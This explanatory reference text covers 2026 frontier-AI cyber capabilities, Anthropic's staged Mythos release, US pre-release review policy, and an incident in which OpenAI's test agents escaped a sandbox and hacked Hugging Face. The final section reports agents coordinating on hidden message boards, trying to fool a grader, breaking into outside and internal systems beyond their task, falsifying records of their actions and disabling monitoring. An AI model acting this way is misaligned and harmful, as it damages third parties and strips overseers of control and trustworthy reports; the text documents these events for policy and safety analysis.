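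Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) called the model "strikingly capable" at computer security in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. In a later paper, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained that exploits had worried them most. Mythos Preview could turn separate flaws into attack steps and join them into a complete attack, and this ability was one of the main reasons for the limited release.

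Anthropic stood to gain from impressive results, so outside tests are stronger evidence than its own. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model was a step up from earlier frontier models. It found that the model continued a trend of improvement in capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a prepared system to find hidden text, and improved significantly in simulated attacks with many steps. Epoch AI, a research group, gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks to check whether people were exaggerating the model's abilities, and concluded that the model was a major advance in exploit development.

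The institute also found that the model could not reliably carry out attacks on well-defended networks by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*. The institute therefore recommended ordinary precautions, such as regular patching and strong access controls. The evidence supports Anthropic's claim of a large jump in ability, but organisations with good security were not helpless against the model.

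### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called the limited release Project Glasswing. News of the model had already leaked because the company misconfigured its website software and exposed a draft blog post. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the draft warned of models whose attacks would "far outpace the efforts of defenders".

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners: Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Fortune (2026) reported that roughly 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. They were to use the model to find and repair flaws in their own products and in shared open-source code, and the launch partners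 were to share what they learned. Before the next version came out in June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, about half a day of its third-quarter revenue. Running the model would have cost Anthropic less than the credits' face value. According to the website Claude Fast, partners paid $25 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads) and $125 per million output tokens (those it writes), five times the price of Claude Opus 4.7.

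The sales that Anthropic gave up probably cost it more, though they are hard to estimate. Its first public model of this class came out on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement. If an immediate public release would have raised revenue by 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the nine-week wait would have cost about $400 million at the company's average daily revenue in the second quarter. The true figure could be much lower if Anthropic was short of computing power, because it could use the same chips to run its other models for paying customers.

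### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The June release was called Claude Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version in less than three months. Fable 5 came with safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. On the same day, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5, the successor to the preview, for a small group of partners.

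Three days later, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department cited national security and ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to both models. It used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the company shut the models down for everyone late that night. Anthropic probably had little choice, because an AI company rarely knows its users' nationalities. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised developers to consider whether they needed to check users' nationalities.

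Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, ending a standoff that lasted 18 days according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick cited a government evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion means that a technology reaches people or uses the government has not approved. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide but Mythos 5 only for a set of American organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

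"National security" and "diversion" are broad grounds, and neither identifies a test that Fable 5 failed. Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor before the order. The Center for AI Safety wrote earlier in 2026 that no other AI company had faced government sanctions like those against Anthropic. It is hard to know how much the June decision reflected concerns about the model rather than the company.

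The order was also a blunt way to control a risk, because it took the model away from American customers the government had not meant to exclude, and from security teams as well as possible attackers. A review before launch could have raised the same concerns before people began to rely on the model. Concern about Mythos also led to Executive Order 14409, which introduced a voluntary review of new models.

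### One model with two sets of safeguards

The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a base model. Fable has conservative safeguards and is for general use. Mythos drops the restrictions in areas such as cybersecurity, and only selected partners can use it. Anthropic kept this arrangement for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November 2026.

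Fable may therefore refuse a security engineer who needs a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious, while an approved colleague gets help with the same request from Mythos. Organisations applied for access to the previous version, Mythos 5.1, through their Anthropic or cloud account managers. Anthropic also had a vetting programme for cyber defenders and another, run with the US government, for life scientists. As of September, access was limited to American organisations, according to *How to Use Claude Mythos* on the personal website mythos.one.

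This way, Anthropic can sell the ability to most customers without offering all of them its most dangerous uses. But the ability is still in Fable, so the public's protection depends on filters that attackers will try to get past. Paying customers also want those filters to interrupt them less, and Anthropic has already adjusted Fable 5's biology safeguards to substantially reduce false alarms, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

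### Was the head start worth it?

The argument for a staged release is that defenders can repair flaws before attackers get a similar tool. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) gives this as the reason for first serving open-source maintainers and companies critical to the internet. Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the restriction "sounds necessary". The thousands of flaws discovered suggest that defenders had many to repair.

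However, a flaw remains until someone writes and tests a repair and users install it, so the number of flaws that Mythos found overstates how much safer its partners had become by June. The nine weeks also gave Anthropic time to prepare the safeguards for Fable 5, and outsiders time to publish their tests while few people could misuse the model.

The drawback of this approach is that a private company decides who gets better protection. Even after the expansion, Project Glasswing covered only about 200 organisations, and its launch partners included some of the world's richest companies. A small hospital benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, but it can't use Mythos to examine its own software. The later restriction to American organisations left foreign defenders further behind, even though a flaw in widely used software is dangerous in every country.

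Describing a model as too dangerous to sell is also excellent advertising for it. The Decoder asked whether Mythos was really too dangerous to release, a fair question given that a public version followed nine weeks later. Either Anthropic built good enough safeguards very quickly, or it had been more cautious than necessary in April. The British and Epoch AI results make it unlikely that the company invented the danger, but they do not show whether good filters could have allowed an earlier release.

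A head start also loses its value when rivals catch up. Anthropic expected that to take 6 to 18 months, according to the technology site Yaabot, which would mean between October 2026 and October 2027. The Decoder reported in the spring that comparable models were probably not far behind. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated Critical for cybersecurity, on 17 November, just over seven months after Mythos Preview's release. The rating is not a direct comparison between the two models, and a rival may have matched Mythos Preview earlier, so seven months is best read as an upper estimate of the lead. That is enough time to fix a browser and get the update to most of its users, but not to replace hospital or power station equipment that no longer receives updates.

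## The US government's voluntary review of new models

Because of Claude Mythos, parts of the US government came to favor examining powerful models before they became widely available. In May 2026 the White House drafted an executive order that would have given national security agencies up to 90 days with a new model before its release. President Trump called off the signing, then signed a weaker version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. It allows up to 30 days, and companies can decline to take part. Within four weeks, while officials were still designing the review, the government had nevertheless forced Anthropic to shut down two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold one back.

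### From 90 days to 30

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, was already testing models by agreement with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. By May 2026 every major American developer had joined and CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, as SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* reported. Developers sometimes gave CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards.

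After Mythos, some officials wanted more than this. CAISI's experts do not necessarily have access to classified information or the intelligence agencies' knowledge of advanced hacking (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). The Commerce Department wanted to keep its lead in testing, and the intelligence agencies wanted to take it over. Kevin Hassett, the President's chief economic adviser, suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him.

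The draft order that came out of these arguments let developers choose whether to submit a model and ruled out compulsory licensing. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes it as about as modest as a serious government response could be. The White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May, then cancelled it roughly three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and that it could "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead over China.

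David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, had called the President that morning. He reportedly argued that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement in practice and slow releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Earlier that week he had attended official briefings on the order and indicated that he would not oppose it. Kahn reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies build rival models, made similar calls. Musk has denied the account of his role. Much of the story comes from unnamed officials, and one source said more simply that Trump "just hates regulation", so the calls may have mattered less than the press coverage suggested.

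Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the voluntary review, as did Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Some of Trump's supporters wanted the government to go further. Steve Bannon, his former adviser, and more than 60 others signed a letter asking him to test and approve powerful models before release. Their letter makes it hard to describe the dispute as one between the industry and its critics. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, 79% of Republican voters supported government testing and 87% supported letting the government block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns for such rules, which is a reason for some caution about its poll.

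Sacks's worry about speed was partly justified. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, accepted that a company taking part would release its model later than one that stayed out. They also cited a three-month period in which companies had released six models. At that rate, the government would be examining six models at a time with 90-day reviews, rather than the two it would examine with 30-day reviews, and CAISI might not have had enough staff.

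Whether 30 days of testing is better than 90 also depends on how much the worst accident would cost. In this reference's simple model of testing, which uses invented starting numbers, cutting the test period from 90 days to 30 lowers the expected total cost from $456 million to $262 million, because testers find most flaws in the first month. If the worst accident would cost $100 billion instead of $10 billion, the same cut raises the total from about $506 million to $1.27 billion. Someone who mainly fears expensive computer break-ins can therefore reasonably prefer the shorter period, but it is hard to defend for someone who fears a catastrophe.

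Trump signed the new version without a ceremony. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, also welcomed it but complained that the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled" the year before. He was referring to President Biden's AI rules, many of which Trump had repealed on returning to office.

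### What the order provides

Section 3 of the White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out the review. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up two things, in consultation with other officials.

The agencies had to develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how well a model can hack. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not define. The director of the NSA, which collects electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, then decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of CISA.

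The other is a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The government must protect the developer's trade secrets and guard against leaks. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, and these partners get early access to the model so they can better secure critical infrastructure.

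The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, though many news stories, including O'Brien's, described them as the 30 days before public release. In a staged release with a nine-week gap, like the one between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, the government could first see a model about three months before the public does. The draft's 90 days reportedly ran up to release, so the cut from 90 days to 30 may be smaller than it looks for some models. But 30 days is only a maximum, and the text would also allow a review of a few hours.

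Section 3 does not require a developer to fix problems the government finds, and gives the government no power to stop a release. Its last paragraph rules out interpreting the section as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This conceded little, according to the legal website Just Security, because the President could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute authorizing it. The White House also said on the day of the signing that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

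Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction but objected to the NSA director's discretion. He said that without a public standard for choosing models or partners, the government could "weaponize" the policy against a company it was already fighting, such as Anthropic.

### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Ten days later the Commerce Department issued its export-control order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the decision apparently stemmed from an Amazon report about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, suggested that the episode might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

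The legal basis also looked doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog called the export rules a strained fit. The Biden administration had planned an export category covering model weights, but in May 2025 Trump's officials had cancelled the rule creating it.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the best-documented case of a review under the new policy. OpenAI showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities in advance, and planned to release the model to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead started with a small group of partners and told the government who they were, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the change "bad news" when he announced it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had to split access into restricted tiers after officials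 assessed the model's capabilities. Axios reported on 8 July, twelve days after the limited launch, that the administration had approved a broad release.

This review differed from the one in the order. Under section 3, the government gets the model before the trusted partners do. With GPT-5.6, the partners already had the model, and the government was deciding when the public could have it, which section 3 does not mention. The delay was short, however, and OpenAI agreed to it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, noted that nobody had defined when the review period started, what would justify extending it or what would happen when it ended. Without a published finding, there is no way to judge whether the twelve-day delay made the model any safer.

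The government had also influenced access before the order. Kahn reported in May that the White House had blocked Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies. OpenAI was widening access to GPT-5.5 without the same scrutiny, although tests by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute had found it almost as capable as Mythos. Anthropic announced its expansion to 150 more organisations on the day Trump signed the order. By August roughly 100 organisations had approval to use the restricted models, according to De Mooy, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them.

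### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was complete but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that officials had met their deadline and that the tests would measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The White House arranged to meet the industry the next day. It announced no agreements afterwards and did not explain how it would evaluate models, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

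The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) still asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who had seen it and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question was relevant because in late September the White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until it had made sure that American systems were secure, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). If the companies agreed, a policy meant to add scrutiny also removed scrutiny by one of the few government testers that publish detailed results.

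Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, and in September the government sent the group 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest. The pages did show that Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, took part in the discussions. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer called such secrecy "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the group.

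Keeping part of the framework secret makes sense because a developer that knew the test questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, and detailed results might show attackers what to try. But these reasons do not apply to the number of reviews, how long they took or how they ended. De Mooy accepts classified tests but wants the government to publish that information, along with the kinds of ability that trigger a review. Export rules have worked this way for decades, openly stating which encryption key lengths and computer speeds needed attention while the government's assessment methods stayed classified.

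A public trigger for AI would be harder to write. A common proposal is to base it on the amount of computing used in training. The European Union sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and an American bill proposes 10²⁶. This measure is convenient because developers know the figure before training begins. But they can plan a training run to stay just below the threshold, and better algorithms produce more capable models with the same computing. Post-training can also add dangerous skills with little extra computing. De Mooy would use such a number only to select models for closer testing. The NSA's benchmark measures hacking ability more directly, but companies cannot use it to plan ahead if they don't know the threshold.

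### CAISI loses ground

The government's most experienced testers lost influence as the new review took shape. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported in June that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out the order. Senator Ted Budd asked the White House in a letter to let CAISI publish its research where possible, arguing that more research from its experts would help American developers compete (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

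Despite the pause, NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, still posted assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models released in June and August. The developer had published the weights of both, so the reports exposed no trade secrets. But the American public now had more official information about Chinese models than about the American ones it was far more likely to use.

CAISI was only peripherally involved in the decisions on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The article judged that the centre had the right expertise but lacked money, authority and influence. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department did not publicly explain why. NIST's director took over temporarily, according to Morris's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*.

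The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In early November it still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This does not mean that anyone has altered a test result, but the White House has been in open conflict with one of the companies whose models the centre tests, and without published results outsiders could not tell whether politics had affected any of them.

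Trump also announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. The NSA was already in charge of designating models, so Clayton's appointment gave the intelligence agencies another leading role in AI policy.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary safety agreement. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes AI chips. The same day Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which explains the agreement's title and the testing centre's new name.

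The text fills a single page, followed by a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- The company monitors a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and making sure that models do not break into systems in unintended ways.
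- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The clause about break-ins followed several incidents in which models being tested reached outside systems, including those of other companies.

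The accord is broader than section 3 of the executive order. It applies during training, covers biological and chemical dangers as well as hacking, and asks for outside auditors, which the NSA's process does not include. But it is weaker in one important respect, because no government official examines the model. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance also preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

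The signatories and their host disagreed about what they had achieved. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump's leadership for companies "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Until then, a company under pressure can abandon them, much as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The board committee is probably the most useful part, because directors who have received a written warning from an auditor will find it harder to claim ignorance later.

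### A licence in practice, or too weak a review?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the United States now in effect licenses frontier models. It says the shutdown of Fable 5 was an implied threat, which OpenAI had in mind when it agreed two weeks later to delay GPT-5.6. An administration with this power could favour a company in which the President's family had invested, or give one political party early access to a model before an election. These abuses are hypothetical, but secrecy would make them hard to detect. The James Madison Institute, a right-leaning think tank, fears that any official power to block releases will become a political tool. It would prefer that companies share important new models with CAISI a few weeks before release, without giving the government new legal powers.

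The events of June and July support part of this argument. The government asked for a delay and got it, and OpenAI waited for approval before its broad launch. But these events do not show that every new model needs permission, since a licence would cover all developers and the known interventions involved only two. No company has publicly tested what happens if it refuses. Just Security expected courts to block a compulsory scheme immediately, but even a developer that would win in court is usually better off waiting twelve days. A lawsuit takes time and damages goodwill, and the company may also want government contracts.

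Others think the review does too little. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* (Rosen and O'Brien), researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy generally welcomed the order but objected to its exclusive focus on hacking. A model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone design a pathogen would not qualify for review, nor would one whose main danger was speeding up AI research. They also wanted the NSA to consider models that companies use only internally. Developers can submit models still under development, but the order's 30-day period is counted back from a release to partners. A model that never leaves the company has no such date and could escape review.

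The same researchers wanted longer access, because outside evaluators had struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them. This complaint seems weaker than the one about scope. Thirty days is long by current standards, since METR had 15 days with OpenAI's o3 and SecureBio had 18 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Testers can also automate much of the testing for hacking. A month would be too short for the slow biological tests that the order leaves out. Agencies could also run short of time if they spend the same weeks using the model to find flaws in their own systems.

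The NSA's double role is a more serious problem. As the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out, the agency helps to set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. The federation proposes that the assessments be checked by government-funded research centres with security clearance, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already work for the defence department and do not depend on AI developers for money. This would add time and cost, but the centres could examine the tests independently while keeping them secret. The federation also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners.

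Both groups of critics can be right, because the written rules are narrow but the government has gone beyond them. Some of De Mooy's proposals would address both criticisms. Each review would have a time limit, after which the developer could release the model unless the government cited a legal power to hold it back. Every decision would come with written reasons and a right of appeal. Companies could then plan their launches, and the public would at least learn that a review had taken place and how it ended.

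The President could impose most of these rules on his own agencies with another order, but he could not use one to make every developer take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the voluntary approach leaves gaps if major developers decline, and raises the question of whether Congress should require testing before release. It also notes that the order came with no new money, so the agencies required to run the review must pay for the staff and computers from their existing budgets.

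## The attack on Hugging Face by AI agents under test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets that developers share with one another. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The federal review examines a model in the weeks before its developer shares it, but most of these agents ran on a model that OpenAI never planned to release.

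### What OpenAI was testing

OpenAI used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could break into computer systems. In each task, an agent must use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. To find the upper limit of the models' ability, OpenAI ran the tests without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products. It relied on a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access, to contain the agents, but they could still reach an internal store of software packages.

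Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no model had ever solved 198 of them. OpenAI had also given some agents far more time to reason than its customers get, and had trained its main research model to be persistent. An agent with an impossible task and so much time to reason kept looking for other ways to pass.

### Two months of warnings

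Agents had been leaving each other notes in the package store since 12 May, when one asked for a file it was missing. In late May a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using these notes and also found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it.

The agents' heavy use of the store crashed it on 4 July. OpenAI discovered that someone had gained administrator control. The company rebuilt the store, which erased the notes, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. In its technical report, OpenAI admits that the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

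### The attack

The agents had a new message board by 8 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that used it over the next five days, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

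The agents quickly used a shortcut to work out the flags. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and expected a grader to check their records and fail any agent that cheated. Hundreds of them divided up the work of finding a way to fool the grader. Some thought Hugging Face might hold clues to how the grader worked, and on 10 July one found login credentials for the site exposed on the internet.

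By the afternoon of 11 July, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Within 13 hours they had gained administrator-level control over several groups of its machines. About 700 agents took part. Many acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. A few refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

The agents were trying to fool a grader that did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting their answers days earlier.

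At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators that METR had identified. METR suspected that an outside process had shut them down but did not know which one. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Over the next six days, agents turned to OpenAI's own network, and on 19 July they gained full control of a cluster of research computers. Some of these agents ran on a second internal model and used keys that earlier agents had left behind.

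Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI began investigating after an alarm about unusual use of credentials, and on 20 July the two companies compared evidence and found that they were probably looking at the same attackers. OpenAI took nine days to learn that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

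The agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers, taken credentials and some internal data, and copied four private collections of source code. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Hugging Face found no sign of changes to public models or datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. No OpenAI customer data was affected.

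Hugging Face had to replace credentials and rebuild machines, and it hired forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, ITPro reported in *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The request was for future defences, so the figure is a poor measure of what the attack cost.

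### What METR could examine

Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August, four more than planned. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them almost 1,200 more, with some overlap, covering nearly all the agents that had used the message board. Without the extra days, METR would have known much less about how agents not central to the attack behaved.

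The investigators could read the agents' messages and private reasoning, and they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. Their agreement covered seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, and excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own computers, the effectiveness of the company's safeguards and its plans to prevent a repeat. The public therefore has independent evidence of what the agents did, but must rely mostly on OpenAI's account of what caused it and whether the remedies will work.

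There was also far too much material for three people to read. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for much of the analysis, and could not rule out that it had misled them. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, though the cases METR found were only small trials.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR wrote that the text mentions any important removals it knew of. It also acknowledged making some editorial choices to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected to OpenAI's terms and wanted the kind of access and independence that American crash investigators have. METR has said that a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks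 or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### When testing is the danger

News of the government's approval of GPT-5.6 came on 8 July, the day the agents set up their new message board. A review tied to a model's release would not have prevented this attack, because the main model had no release date and the harm came from the kind of test that such a review requires. Some proposals for a testing body would therefore extend oversight to models that companies use only internally.

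Running the same test for longer could have made things worse, because agents with more time to reason were more likely to join the message board. The simple model of testing, which uses invented starting numbers, counts delay as the only cost of another day. If each day of testing also carries a 0.1% chance of a $5 billion accident, the expected daily cost rises by $5 million and the best test period falls from 32 days to 18. If the developer could remove that risk by spending $1 million a day on containment, the best period would rise to 29 days and the expected total cost would fall from $383 million to $291 million.

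Containment also needs people with the time and authority to stop a test. OpenAI had an alarm on 27 June and an outage a week later, and resumed testing within three days of the outage. OpenAI does not say in its accounts whether anyone felt pressed to keep to a schedule. Even a week's pause to find out what the agents had been doing would have been a minor disruption compared with what followed.

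### What OpenAI changed and what it cost

OpenAI already had monitors that searched models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had not run them on these tests. It estimated that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It now requires these monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in evaluation or in reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of training. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also tightened its sandboxes and began training models to stop when a task is broken.

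The incident slowed OpenAI's research. The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and alignment. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It described "significant cost and delays" but gave no figures. Eight days later it published the system card for GPT-6 Astra, so the slowdown did not stop it from launching products.

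The new monitors also have limits. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other developers face similar problems, and METR noted reports of improvised message boards in incidents involving their agents.

### California's lawsuit

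In September, a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the attack, arguing that the company is responsible for what its agents do, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

The state argues that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, partly by assuring the public that it tested its models securely when it did not. It also calls the company's practices a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers or obstructs the community at large. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its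 agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up its profits from the risky practices. He is also seeking repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If the court counted only 80 violations, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total, a negligible sum for OpenAI. A different way of counting could produce a much larger sum. The court order and the claim on profits probably matter more, because they could make OpenAI bear costs that would otherwise fall on other people.

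OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said it would keep working with the attorney general's office.

OpenAI can argue that the attack was unforeseeable because the agents used flaws nobody knew about. The state has a good answer in the warnings of May and June. If OpenAI already knew that agents were getting out of the sandbox, the state does not need to show that the company could have predicted each step of the attack. The complaint says OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, whereas OpenAI says its own alarm came first, but by both accounts it found out days after the break-in.

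### A useful warning or a lucky escape

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". The hopeful reading is that a young industry learns from incidents like this one. The damage was limited, Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, and the two companies cooperated. The agents left a detailed record of their reasoning, which exposed specific faults that OpenAI could fix. The agents were also pursuing a narrow goal, a better test score. METR found that they tried to hide their cheating from an automated grader, but saw no sign in their reasoning that they meant to deceive people.

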